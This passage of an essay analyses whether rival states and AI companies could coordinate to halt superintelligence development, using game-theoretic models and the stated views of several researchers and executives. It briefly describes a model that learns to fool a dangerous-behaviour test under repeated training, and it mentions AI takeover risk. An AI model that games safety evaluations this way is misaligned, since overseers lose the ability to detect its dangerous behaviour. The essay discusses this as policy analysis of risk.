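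In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this central to their case for cooperation. They call the stag hunt a trust dilemma and illustrate it with a game in which each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one side defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make cooperation best in every case and contradict their text.) They think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough, because the payoff for mutual cooperation is so much higher than for mutual defection.

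A state that cares only about its own survival might build superintelligence despite the danger. For example, American leaders might see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, building looks safer. But the 20% is a guess about what China will do, so a reliable agreement that cut it to 5% would reverse the decision without changing anybody's values or view of the technology.

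### When one side is not convinced

In the models so far, both states believe the same thing about the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume this outright, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for later work. Shared belief is a large assumption, because informed people disagree widely about the danger.

Suppose one state puts the chance of extinction at 10% and the other puts it at 20%. The first state races because it expects racing to turn out better for it whatever the other does. The second would gladly keep an agreement, but it can see that its rival will race, and it prefers racing too (−16) to holding back alone (−24). Both therefore race, although each thinks mutual restraint would be better. One state that isn't worried enough to hold back is enough to break restraint, and because the more worried state then acts the same way, an outside observer could easily conclude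 that neither was afraid.

Suspicion alone can have the same effect. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two companies that develop a technology until each decides to stop permanently. Further development may trigger a disaster that ends both companies' profits, but until then a company that has stopped keeps earning from what it has built. Each company suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. When the danger is high enough that each would stop if the other did, the outcome depends on how much they trust each other. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the companies may stop immediately or may race until disaster. With a lot of trust, two sensible companies are very unlikely to race forever.

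Many Americans suspect that China would never stop racing to build superintelligence. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 essay, argues that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence. Their strategy was to stay a year or two behind American models and win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons, and the essay reasons that nobody who expected superintelligence would be so relaxed about that gap. If this is right, Chinese leaders expect neither the benefits nor the danger of superintelligence, so they have little reason to rush towards it but also little reason to make sacrifices to avoid it. A rival that expected the benefits but not the danger would be the hardest to restrain.

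A state that doubts a race would cause extinction may still have other reasons to avoid one. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who wants to race for military dominance must also expect the race to be dangerous. If superintelligence could disable a nuclear deterrent, a rival would have good reason to attack the data centres before the project finished. If the project succeeded, the few people controlling it would be well placed to seize power at home. In the worked example, a state that put the chance of extinction at 1% but saw a further 15% chance of a war just as bad would be past the threshold.

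The game shows how much depends on whether leaders who are now unconvinced come to see the danger in time. Whether they could is a separate question, which depends on the scattered judgments of many people.

### Retaliation and conditional promises

So far, both states have also had to make a single choice without seeing the other's. Real rivals can watch each other and change course, and game theorists have long known that this can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. If the players meet repeatedly and care enough about the future, each can use a strategy called a grim trigger, cooperating for as long as the other does and threatening to defect forever after a single betrayal. This works only if the players don't know which round is the last. If they do know, they will defect in that round because nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have no reason to cooperate in the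 round before, and so on back to the start.

AGI complicates this because its arrival ends the game. Abraham and colleagues therefore give it a fixed chance of arriving in each round, and let the countries benefit from ordinary AI until then. Cooperation is easier to sustain when arrival in any one round is unlikely and when steady development benefits the countries more in the meantime than mutual acceleration. If the chance of arrival is high, countries can expect fewer future rounds in which to punish a cheat. An agreement matters most in the last months before somebody could build superintelligence, but it should be harder to keep then than while superintelligence is still distant.

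*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. Two companies choose at every moment how fast to advance their AI, from a full stop to top speed, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Danger arises only when the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research, and it grows with the gap. Each company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. The paper compares permanent racing with keeping pace with safety research. Of these two, only racing is an equilibrium if the danger is low. If the danger is moderate, both are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects of the other. If the danger is high, only keeping pace is an equilibrium.

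The boundaries between these regions depend on three quantities: the rate α at which a company's own progress raises its profits, the rate β at which its rival's progress lowers them, and the speed g of safety research as a fraction of top development speed. Pacing becomes possible when the danger reaches (1 − g)(α − β), and racing stops being an equilibrium above (1 − g)α. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The danger in that example is 0.9, which lies between the two boundaries, so the companies could settle into either pattern. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries and so favours pacing.

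In the high-danger region, a leading company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, which is the opposite of Tan's result. The results differ because Tan's leader loses nearly everything by letting the other side deploy first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader sets the level of danger for both companies, so slowing down shrinks its lead but makes everyone safer until the follower catches up. Which model fits depends on whether superintelligence brings one sudden, decisive victory or a long series of advantages. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also makes the cautious assumption that companies lose only their profits in a disaster, and slowing down would be easier for executives who also wanted to avoid dying.

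Secrecy makes pacing harder at moderate levels of danger. If a company can develop new models internally for some time before its rival learns of them, it can build a lasting lead before the rival retaliates, and beyond a certain delay pacing collapses. Armstrong and colleagues found, however, that knowing rivals' abilities increases the risk. With two hostile teams and the same settings as before, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a close rival tempts the leader to cut corners. The two findings concern different information, since knowing that a rival is close behind can be harmful even if knowing that it has stopped is helpful. In *Racing to Ruin*, though, detecting a stop faster can at first tempt each company to wait for the other to stop.

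In a conditional commitment, a state openly threatens to retaliate by racing if a rival races. Katzke and Futerman doubt that promises can bind states when their survival is at stake. But a state would need little to hold it to this promise, because it would want to race anyway if its rival did.

The state that put the danger at 10% gains 3.5 if it cheats and nobody reacts in time, but it gets −5.5 if the other side catches up and makes it an even race. If the chance of such a response is above 39%, cheating is worse on average than holding. For a state that puts the danger at 5%, the threshold is about 97%, so detection and response would have to be nearly perfect to deter it. At 1%, no response is enough, because the state prefers even a two-sided race to holding.

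So a conditional deal can restrain a rival that is only half convinced of the danger. A rival that sees almost no danger has to change its mind, submit to force or receive something in return for holding back. In principle there is room for a bargain. The state that puts the danger at 20% would be 16 points better off if the race never happened, while a rival that puts it at 1% would give up only 3.95 points by forgoing an even race. But each government measures points on its own private scale, so they cannot trade them. Tan proposes sharing the prize instead, together with heavy liability for unsafe deployment. If the states in the example agreed in advance that each would get 5 points whoever won, the level of expected danger below which a state would race alone would drop from 13% to under 5%, and neither state would gain anything by joining a race that the other had started.

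### Leaders who want something else

All these models treat a state or a company as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that national decisions result from "nested games" among people with their own aims. An American president faces an election every four years, and the party in power may prefer a visible lead now to a safer world later. Internal divisions can also discourage racing, because if Katzke and Futerman are right that the project that won the race would concentrate power in very few hands, legislators, generals and opposition parties have their own reasons to stop it.

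Leaders may also have personal reasons to race. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* observed that getting superintelligence soon could let an individual live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The post's author thought company heads might well reason this way but most government leaders do not. An elderly ruler who reasoned this way would have a much higher threshold of acceptable danger than the people he governs.

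Impatience has a similar effect. Suppose a leader values the prize at 15 today but expects any extinction to come ten years later, and discounts the future by 10% a year. The loss of 100 then counts as about 39, and the threshold for racing alone rises from 13% to 28%. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that impatience makes racing more likely when the danger grows as the race goes on. Tan cites work by Growiec and Prettner in which a greater risk of extinction makes people more impatient, so they invest less in reducing it, which may raise the risk further.

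The most troubling possibility is a leader who would rather risk everyone's death than see the enemy win. Armstrong and colleagues explicitly exclude teams that hate each other so much that they prefer disaster to a rival's victory. The worked example can include such teams, and it separates two attitudes that people often confuse.

A leader who dreads defeat won't necessarily want to race. Suppose that losing is as bad as extinction, so that the loser gets −100 even if humanity survives. The threshold for racing against a side that holds is still 13%, because a rival that isn't building can't win. But the leader needs more confidence that the rival will hold. At a 20% danger, the confidence required rises from 50% to about 85%, which makes an agreement more fragile but still possible.

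For a leader who wants victory so much that they value it at 100 points, against −100 for extinction, the threshold rises to 50%. At a 40% chance of killing everyone, such a leader would still expect to gain 20 points by racing against a rival that had stopped, so reassurance about the rival's good intentions would not remove the incentive to race. But if both raced, the leader's expected payoff would be −11.5, so a rival that could quickly detect the project and catch up might still deter the leader.

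## What people who say it usually mean

People who think superintelligence will probably be safe have good reason to doubt that rivals would agree to give it up. When they say "we cannot coordinate", their doubt about treaties follows from their belief about the technology. Several writers suspect that most people who make the impossibility claim either think superintelligence will probably be safe or assume that the world's leaders think so.

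### Where the diagnosis comes from

Grace pointed out in 2022 that the whole world coordinates on eating hardly any sand. This takes no treaty or inspections, because people know that eating sand is bad for them. If building superintelligence is similarly bad for the builder, spreading accurate information could achieve most of what an agreement would, although irrational people and people with unusual values would still be a problem. But Grace conceded that few people are pessimistic enough to see building it as near-certain death.

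The most direct statement of the diagnosis is on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, under the heading *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* Their answer begins, "Not if they understand the threat." They argue that people who expect some country to break a treaty are picturing leaders who see a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They concede that a reckless state might well take that gamble, but they think the real odds are far worse, because nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence, so whoever builds one will die along with everyone else. They add that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has never used them on its enemies.

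In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, also starts from the premise that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

These statements are about what leaders believe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, focuses more on what the objector believes. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes only for himself. He suggests that people who object to restraint mainly because they find the danger silly or speculative should ask what they would think of restraint if they changed their minds about the danger. He says that people who grant that humanity might need restraint to survive, but oppose it anyway, hold a position that amounts to "our plan is to die" in the futures where restraint is needed.

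### One question and five answers

People who say "we cannot coordinate" may hold any of at least five beliefs. To tell which one someone holds, it helps to ask whether leaders could stop building superintelligence if all of them were convinced that building it would kill everyone.

| What the speaker believes | Likely answer to the question | What the disagreement is really about |
|---|---|---|
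| "I do not think it is that dangerous." | "Yes, but it won't kill everyone." | The technology |
| "Others will never believe it." | "Yes, but they never will be convinced." | Evidence and persuasion |
| "It is dangerous only if the wrong people build it." | "Yes, but it would be safe if we built it." | Whether anybody can control a superintelligence |
| "Stopping costs more than I would pay." | "They could, but I hope they don't." | How much risk the benefits are worth |
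| "Even people who all feared it could not agree." | "No." | Trust, verification and enforcement |

Only the last belief amounts to the claim that coordination is impossible, because it is the only one that implies an agreement would fail even if everyone accepted the danger.

The first belief is common among experts, who disagree widely about the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. People who share LeCun's view would expect a pause to fail for the same reason they would expect a worldwide ban on tractors to fail.

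Some people who say humanity can't coordinate mean that others will never believe in the danger, though they may be very frightened themselves. One objection to a slowdown that Grace had heard by 2022 was that it would require convincing a massive number of people, when it was practically impossible to convince even AI professors. This is a forecast about persuasion, not about what people would do if they were persuaded.

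Grace also reconstructs a typical conversation about the wrong people winning. She tells a friend that there is no incentive to race if the prize is mutual death. The friend replies that humanity may have a small chance of surviving, and that if it does, everything depends on who won. The friend adds that the other side probably has worse values, or would be more foolish, or would ignore her side's safety research. Elon Musk is an extreme case of confidence in one's own project. According to Yudkowsky's essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Musk's stated plan is to build a superintelligence that values truth, which will then keep humans alive because they are useful for generating truths. Somebody who believes this has a reason to want every project except Musk's stopped.

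People can have personal reasons for not wanting to stop AI. Grace lists some that people are less willing to defend in public. Some people hope AI will come soon enough to save them from old age, some love technology and find it painful to side with Luddites, and others find creating a mind out of mathematics too interesting to give up. People with these motives may find it more comfortable to say that nobody can stop AI than to say that they don't want it stopped.

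### People who answer "no"

The best-known argument that even worried governments would race comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, whom *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that if Washington and Beijing ever take AI seriously enough to worry about safety, they will also see that being months behind could mean being behind forever. He argued that any arms control agreement would be "extremely unstable" because either side could easily break out of it and reach superintelligence first. He added that climate treaties had not gone well, even though he thought climate was a far easier problem.

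The belief that AI will be enormously powerful makes leaders afraid of it, but also makes them want it. If the fear and the desire grow together, stronger belief might not produce more restraint, so it isn't enough to answer this argument by saying that leaders just don't understand the threat.

But the leaders in Aschenbrenner's argument only "take safety risk seriously". They don't think building superintelligence kills everyone, and neither does he. Aschenbrenner seems pretty sure that researchers can align superhuman AI, according to *What if we just didn't build AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The prize can tempt leaders only if they have a fair chance of living to enjoy it. So Aschenbrenner answers "no" to a milder question, about leaders who see both a real danger and a good chance of winning.

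The commentator Hunter Ash, quoted in the same post on the prisoner's dilemma, sounds more absolute: "We cannot get out of this arms race even if we wanted to." Ash says he is about as far from an "AI safetyist" as possible, but tries to argue from the safety advocates' own assumptions. Ash argues that nuclear deterrence works because a country can build weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. If a rival secretly builds one and it works, there is no time to retaliate. Ash concludes that holding back makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%.

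That last condition changes the argument, because leaders convinced that superintelligence kills everyone would put the chance far above 50%, and by Ash's own reasoning they could then hold back. Ash also objects that compliance with a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce, but leaves that for another occasion. Without that objection, the argument shows only that people who share Ash's view of the danger should race, which is much less surprising.

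Carlsmith gives better reasons to hesitate before answering "yes". He expects serious barriers to international restraint even with strong political will. One is that an agreement has to permit the safety research it is meant to allow time for. Somebody has to decide which experiments on powerful AI count as safety research and where they happen, and whoever runs the permitted projects could gain a great deal of power over everyone else. Leaders who were all terrified of superintelligence could still quarrel bitterly about these decisions and who gets that power.

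A "yes" to the question is also easier to get than advocates of a ban might like, because the question assumes so much. The median machine-learning researcher in the surveys that Grace cited in 2022 thought AI had a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity. This is close to the 5% that Yudkowsky and Soares's website attributes to leaders who don't understand the threat. The median researcher may be wrong, but on this view leaders must become much more alarmed than a typical expert was in 2022 before the incentive to race disappears.

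It therefore helps to ask the question again with a lower probability of death, because the level at which a speaker's answer changes is much more informative about the disagreement than the original "yes". Someone who thinks leaders would stop if death were certain may think they would race at 20%, or that they would stop at 20% but not at 5%. In the two-state game with invented payoffs, the temptation to cheat disappeared at about 13%.

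Some people can't imagine the danger well enough to judge whether leaders would coordinate to avoid it. Yudkowsky has met otherwise coherent people who find it so hard to imagine superhuman AI as a serious danger that they have trouble working out what would follow if it were one. He was writing about critics who assume that anyone who truly believed in the danger would turn to violence, but the same difficulty could affect judgments about treaties. A person who pictures today's leaders, with today's opinions, negotiating a treaty will conclude that they wouldn't sign it, but to answer the question properly, that person has to picture leaders who expect their own children to die.

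### How "very unlikely" can mean "likely once believed"

Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that the leaders who matter will become convinced of the danger in time. If they do, she thinks the chance of a deal is 60%. If they don't, she thinks it is 2%. Her overall estimate is

0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.06 + 0.018 = 0.078, or 7.8%.

Ana can consistently say that a deal is very unlikely and that it is likely once leaders believe in the danger. Most of her 7.8% comes from the possibility that leaders become convinced, so if she learned of a deal, she should be about 77% confident that they had.

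Ben thinks that leaders will probably be convinced, and puts the chance at 72.5%. But he thinks frightened leaders would have only a 10% chance of reaching a deal, because of cheating and mistrust. Like Ana, he puts the chance at 2% if they aren't convinced. His estimate is

0.725 × 0.10 + 0.275 × 0.02 = 0.0725 + 0.0055 = 0.078, which is also 7.8%.

Ana and Ben would give a pollster the same probability of a deal, but they should respond to it quite differently. If a campaign made leaders 10 percentage points more likely to become convinced, Ana's estimate of a deal would rise by 5.8 points and Ben's by only 0.8. If better ways to detect cheating made a deal between convinced leaders 10 points more likely, Ben's estimate would rise by 7.25 points and Ana's by just 1. Ben's position is close to the impossibility claim itself, whereas Ana's is about what leaders will believe.

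The experts who said in September 2026 that Trump and Xi were unlikely to agree to a slowdown were estimating the total. We can't tell from such a forecast alone whether the expert thinks like Ana or like Ben.

Leaders can be convinced of the risk to different degrees, as Carl Shulman, who helped develop the 2013 model of teams racing to the precipice, pointed out in a comment on *What if we just didn't build AGI?* The American and Chinese governments could stop their own companies from building AI that would overthrow them, if they believed the risk was serious and made it a priority. But Shulman thinks an agreement between the two governments would take much more conviction than controlling companies that had no foreign competition. He considers it "certainly possible" that a broad international deal will delay superintelligence, and extremely plausible that none will.

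Ana could allow for this by adding a middle level. Suppose she gives leaders a 60% chance of staying unmoved, a 30% chance of becoming worried enough to regulate at home, and a 10% chance of becoming fully convinced. If the chances of a deal in these cases are 1%, 5% and 60%, the overall chance of a deal is 8.1%. The middle level is three times as likely as full conviction but adds only 1.5 points to the total, compared with 6 from full conviction. On these figures, campaigners could make progress with politicians for years and still have little effect on the chance of a deal.

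### What Amodei means by "infeasible"

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He added in brackets, referring to Anthropic, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

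The benefits of AI and the possibility of building it safely are reasons to think a pause undesirable, but they have no bearing on whether governments could agree to one. The worry about authoritarian states is an objection only to a pause that those states don't join or don't keep. The passage therefore contains very little support for "infeasible". Amodei's argument for that is in his January essay, where he wrote that autocracies would refuse to stop and nobody could make them. That argument is about agreements, so it would be unfair to treat everything he says on the subject as a disguised opinion about danger.

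The remark in brackets comes close to answering the test question for a single company. Amodei thinks Anthropic would stop if its leaders came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and he doesn't make this depend on what its rivals do. If that belief is enough to stop one company alone, several companies that share it should find it easier to stop together. But he would have to conclude that building AI safely is impossible, and a 10% or 25% chance of catastrophe might not be enough. The promise is also easy for him to make because he doesn't hold that belief.

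Amodei holds that good choices can make the risks small. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei "has to take this position" because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Under this strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", Anthropic builds frontier AI carefully, and other companies copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. If careful work cannot make superintelligence safe, the strategy mostly adds another fast competitor. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts that good choices can make the risks small instead of arguing for it.

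The complaint about the lack of argument is fair. The suggestion about motive is harder to assess, since Amodei's belief may have come before his company. By his account, he first concluded that the size of the risk depends on people's choices, and this belief led to the founding of Anthropic. Ten years later his company depends on the belief, which makes it harder for him to give up. That is a reason to examine his arguments more closely, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

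He also applies "infeasible" selectively. In the same essay, he calls for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and his three-step plan includes coordination with China on safety, so he evidently thinks rivals can achieve some restraint. The distinction could be purely practical, since a complete stop would give everyone a stronger motive to cheat than a speed limit would. But a speed limit also lets Anthropic keep building something that Amodei thinks the world needs, and his unwillingness to give that up may be part of why he considers a stop infeasible.

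### Developers who are afraid and keep building

In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, available on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger gave a very different explanation of what company leaders think. He rejected the idea that talk of extinction is a publicity stunt, pointing out that the concerns are decades old. He thinks the chief executives are desperate, can see that they are a few years away from building something that scares them, and would like somebody to step in and defuse the race. "However, they don't believe that's possible, generally," Krueger said, "and I think that's the mistake."

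If Krueger is right, these executives accept the danger and still think nothing can stop the race, so the diagnosis is wrong about some of the most important people it is supposed to explain. They might believe that coordination is impossible, or only that governments will never be frightened enough to act. Krueger's testimony doesn't settle which, and he was describing what other people believe. But his account fits their public statements that AI is moving too fast.

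Krueger also mentioned reasons other than despair for carrying on. Some people think somebody else will build it anyway, some want to make "tons of money", and some in the industry want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution. The test question wouldn't move the last group, because people who welcome the end of humanity wouldn't show more restraint if they were more convinced that superintelligence would cause it. Krueger's own solution is to cut off the supply of chips and energy for giant data centres, which would slow developers down whether or not they were convinced of the danger.

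Readers of Grace's April 2026 post about the four chief executives offered further explanations. One thought the industry had selected and conditioned many of its leaders for a maniacal dedication to progress, so they have difficulty noticing when progress is against their interests. Another saw the same bias that has caused conventional wars, in which each side overestimates its chance of winning. A third described a supposed consensus at Anthropic that its methods will probably make alignment easy. If alignment is easy, careful companies are just competing for shares of power, and a mutual pause would protect them from very little. All three explanations are about how people judge danger or success, and none of the readers claimed that frightened, clear-headed executives would be unable to make a deal.

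The commenter who expected no pause because the powerful are not afraid also thought that superintelligence would very likely lead to an AI takeover, though not necessarily to extinction, and had put their hope in solving alignment. They would probably agree with Ana, because they doubt that other people believe in the danger. They look like a counterexample to the diagnosis only because they believe in the danger themselves and still say that coordination won't happen.

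### Yudkowsky's change of position

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a harder case, because few people have been surer of the danger and for a time he had almost no hope of coordination. In November 2021 an anonymous questioner asked him whether the outlook was grim mainly for technical or social reasons. He said technical, arguing that even a handful of major governments could not stop somebody else from building AGI a few months or years later unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. The questioner objected that this sounded like a coordination problem for all of humanity. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't been considering a world in which humanity shared a single mind, and that at any remotely plausible level of coordination the problem was technical.

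In June 2022 he gave a more practical reason, writing that humanity could not simply decide not to build AGI because graphics chips were everywhere and researchers kept publishing better algorithms.

Yet in 2023 he proposed an international halt in *TIME* magazine, with military force as a last resort against a rogue data centre. By 2026, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he was arguing that only a treaty can work. He still thought superintelligence would kill everyone, so a change of mind about the danger can't explain his new position.

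Yudkowsky's opinion of politicians changed. When the sponsors of a proposed American ban on new data centres asked what he thought of it, he told them that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from another country. They later added a ban on exporting chips to countries without similar rules. He was amazed that his words might have had any effect, and concluded that politicians can be much more sensible than the libertarian books of his youth had led him to expect. His view of the hardware seems to have changed too. In 2022 he described the chips as "everywhere", but in the 2026 essay he describes them as hugely expensive specialised products that governments could collect in a limited number of supervised sites.

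The case shows that a person can be certain of the danger and still think, for reasons unrelated to doubt, that nobody can coordinate to avoid it. If chips really were everywhere, a few programmers who weren't convinced of the danger could undo the work of presidents who all were. But part of his earlier despair depended on belief. He assumed that governments would be unwilling to go to war over AGI, and their willingness depends on how much they fear it. In 2026 he wants the great powers to say openly that superintelligence terrifies them more than using force does. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union hated each other and still cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons, because neither country's leaders expected a nuclear war to go well for them.

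Many others in the AI safety community shared Yudkowsky's view, and Grace's 2022 essay includes a parody of the community at that time. Its members think AI might kill everyone, so they decide to build a godlike, perfectly good AI to prevent it. After fifteen years of failure, somebody suggests trying to stop the dangerous AI instead. They reply that this would involve coordinating many people, and that they may be arrogant but they aren't delusional. Grace complained that the community was more ambitious about engineering than about politics. She also suspected that they treated any pressure towards AI as unlimited, and so saw no value in a delay that couldn't last forever or a rule that missed one project.

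These people worried about extinction more than almost anyone else did. For them, "we cannot coordinate" certainly didn't mean "it isn't that dangerous".

### Does "usually" hold up?

No published survey appears to have asked the same people both how dangerous superintelligence is and whether the world could agree to stop it. Several have asked about the danger alone. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 53% of Americans told Yahoo News and YouGov in October 2025 that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity someday. In February 2026, 63% told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly. So it is risky to assume that an ordinary American who calls a pause impossible thinks AI is safe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned, but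 this doesn't show what they think about coordination.

A useful survey would ask people to estimate the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, the chance of an agreement to stop it, and the chance of an agreement if leaders were convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone. If the diagnosis is right, most people who call an agreement impossible will give a much higher third estimate than second. It would also support the diagnosis if the people who saw the least danger were the most pessimistic about agreements, but that pattern could have another cause. Someone who feels helpless about a danger has a motive to decide that it is small, so despair about coordination may lead to disbelief in the danger, as well as the reverse.

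Other explanations involve no view about danger. *Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a widespread belief that international treaties on AI are impossible. It finds that people who believe this are typically not lawyers and assume only the United States can influence international law. It counters that the European Union, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have all passed laws on AI within three years. National laws are weak evidence that a worldwide ban could work, but the explanation is plausible, because many people have never thought about how treaties are made and repeat what they have heard.

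Even a perfect survey wouldn't refute the impossibility claim, because learning why people believe something doesn't show that it is false. Someone who thinks superintelligence is harmless might still be right that inspectors could never find a hidden project. The suspicion about motives also applies to both sides. Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if careful developers can make AI safe, and MIRI's campaign makes sense only if governments can enforce a ban.

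People can test this diagnosis over the next few years. If the impossibility claim rests mostly on doubts about the danger, fewer people should make it as those doubts fade. *AI is not inevitable*, a LessWrong post, predicts almost the reverse, that "it's inevitable" will become the only argument left against stopping as more people accept the danger. So far the evidence is mixed. As AI advanced faster, Amodei went from calling a substantial slowdown untenable to campaigning for a slower pace, which the diagnosis would predict. But he still calls a pause infeasible, and Yudkowsky changed his mind about coordination but not about the danger.

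On this evidence, "often" is easier to defend than "usually". What people mean by the claim still matters in practice because, as Carlsmith notes, predictions of defection can be self-fulfilling. A president who keeps hearing that "China will never stop" may conclude that no evidence would persuade Beijing, when many of the people saying it only mean that they are not very worried themselves.

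## Whether belief in the danger could spread in time

The second premise of the impossibility claim is that too few of the people in charge will come to believe in the danger before somebody builds the system that kills everyone. Anyone who thinks that rivals would stop once they were frightened still has to explain how they would become frightened in time. Each leader would also have to know that the others believe in the danger, because a frightened leader who feels alone will probably keep building.

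### Why private fear is not enough

Suppose the heads of five AI companies have dinner together. Each privately thinks that the next few years of research could kill everyone, and each would stop if the other four did. But each has watched the others hire researchers and buy chips, concludes that they are not worried, and says nothing. They all carry on with their research, which gives each of them more evidence that the others are not worried. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

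Privately telling each government that the others are afraid might not be enough. In the two-state game with a 20% chance of extinction, a state does best to hold back only if it is at least 50% confident that its rival will. Suppose American leaders are 90% sure that Chinese leaders are as afraid as they are, but think the Chinese see only a 40% chance that America will hold back. The Chinese would then race despite their fear, so the Americans should expect a race and join it.

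The two governments lack common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Public events are a good way to create it. If the five executives had said what they thought at dinner, each would have heard it and seen the others hear it. But an executive might say it only to put the others off guard, so an act that required a sacrifice, such as publicly halting a training run, would be more convincing.

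Something like the dinner may be happening on a larger scale. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn. Only 5% wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible, and 64% wanted nobody to develop it, either ever or until it is proven safe. Yet around half expected advanced AI to arrive quickly and with minimal safeguards. They may have been right about what the companies would do, and the pollsters didn't ask what they thought their neighbours wanted. But people who expect something to happen anyway have little reason to spend time opposing it.

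### How pessimism can make itself true

In a stag hunt, a forecast can change the outcome. Suppose each of the two states is 60% confident that the other will hold, so both hold. Then a year of speeches claiming that the other side will never stop lowers that confidence to 40%. Both states now race, even though the technology, the danger and their interests haven't changed. A historian would probably conclude that the speeches had been right, although they caused the race they predicted.

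In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A Chinese official who read this would mostly learn that the United States was unlikely to pause. If Beijing had been willing to stop on condition that Washington did, the remark gave it a reason not to. A Chinese minister could say the same about the Americans, and both officials could believe what they said.

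The pessimists may still be right. If a rival would gain by racing whatever anybody else did, then "they won't stop" is accurate. A single government also risks more by being wrongly optimistic than by being wrongly pessimistic, since holding back alone is the worst outcome in a stag hunt. An adviser can't responsibly tell a president to simply trust Beijing.

But frightened rivals may race too, so an offer to stop would test their willingness to stop together better than the race itself does. Grace remarked in 2022 that if only fear of China keeps the United States from acting, then China is in a great position to propose a mutual slowdown. The same holds for the United States if only fear of it keeps China from acting. Either government would give up little by publicly offering to stop if the other verifiably stops, and everyone would learn much more from a refusal than from another speech.

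### The last step may look like all the others

A commenter on Grace's essay raised a good objection to her comparison with eating sand, which people avoid without any treaty. The commenter argued that people will only ever choose whether to build an AI that is 1% better than the current best one, never whether to build superintelligence or leave it alone. Most of the time this goes well and brings prettier artwork or better predictions about proteins. At some level of capability it stops going well. Nobody knows where that level is, and the commenter expected most people to put it too high, so the step that creates a dangerous superintelligence would look to them like building "a mildly better chatbot".

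A developer that judged the danger only by its own record would feel safer after each successful improvement, including those just before the fatal one. An old rule estimates the chance of a first failure after a run of successes by dividing one by the number of successes plus two. By this rule, a developer that had made 30 improvements without a catastrophe would put the chance that the next improvement causes one at about 3%. After 100 improvements, the estimate would fall to about 1%.

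Other readers of the essay weren't convinced. One pointed out that the same reasoning ought to make it easy to relax the rules on nuclear power by 1% at a time, which it plainly isn't. Another replied that a small rule takes almost as much political effort as a large one, whereas companies make small improvements in AI by default. This seems right, and it suggests that the objection is weaker where a builder needs permission for each step, as with a new drug or reactor. The builder then has to show that the step is safe, and it doesn't help much that the step is small.

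The people who judge the steps also have reasons to judge them leniently. *People will try to make ASI*, a dialogue on a personal website about artificial superintelligence (ASI), gives several. AI companies would find it extremely convenient to believe that their products are safe, and a researcher would find it very inconvenient to conclude that they should give up an enjoyable, prestigious and well-paid job. People also get used to new abilities, as they did with fluent conversation with a machine, which felt astonishing for a short time and now feels normal. Those who have called the worriers idiots would have to swallow their pride to agree with them. Impressive new abilities won't frighten people at a company whose whole aim is to produce them.

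The dialogue also suggests that a company that has spent a fortune on a model will not want to discard it when a test for dangerous behaviour comes out positive. The company will be tempted to keep training the model until the test comes out negative, which may only mean that the model has learned to fool the test.

Still, progress in 2026 has looked more like leaps than a series of 1% steps, and leaps are easier to notice. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra in September as a generational leap, and within days announced that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But outsiders learned of the second leap only because OpenAI told them. If the fatal step happens inside a company before a product is released, the public may have nothing to react to.

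### One mistaken optimist is enough

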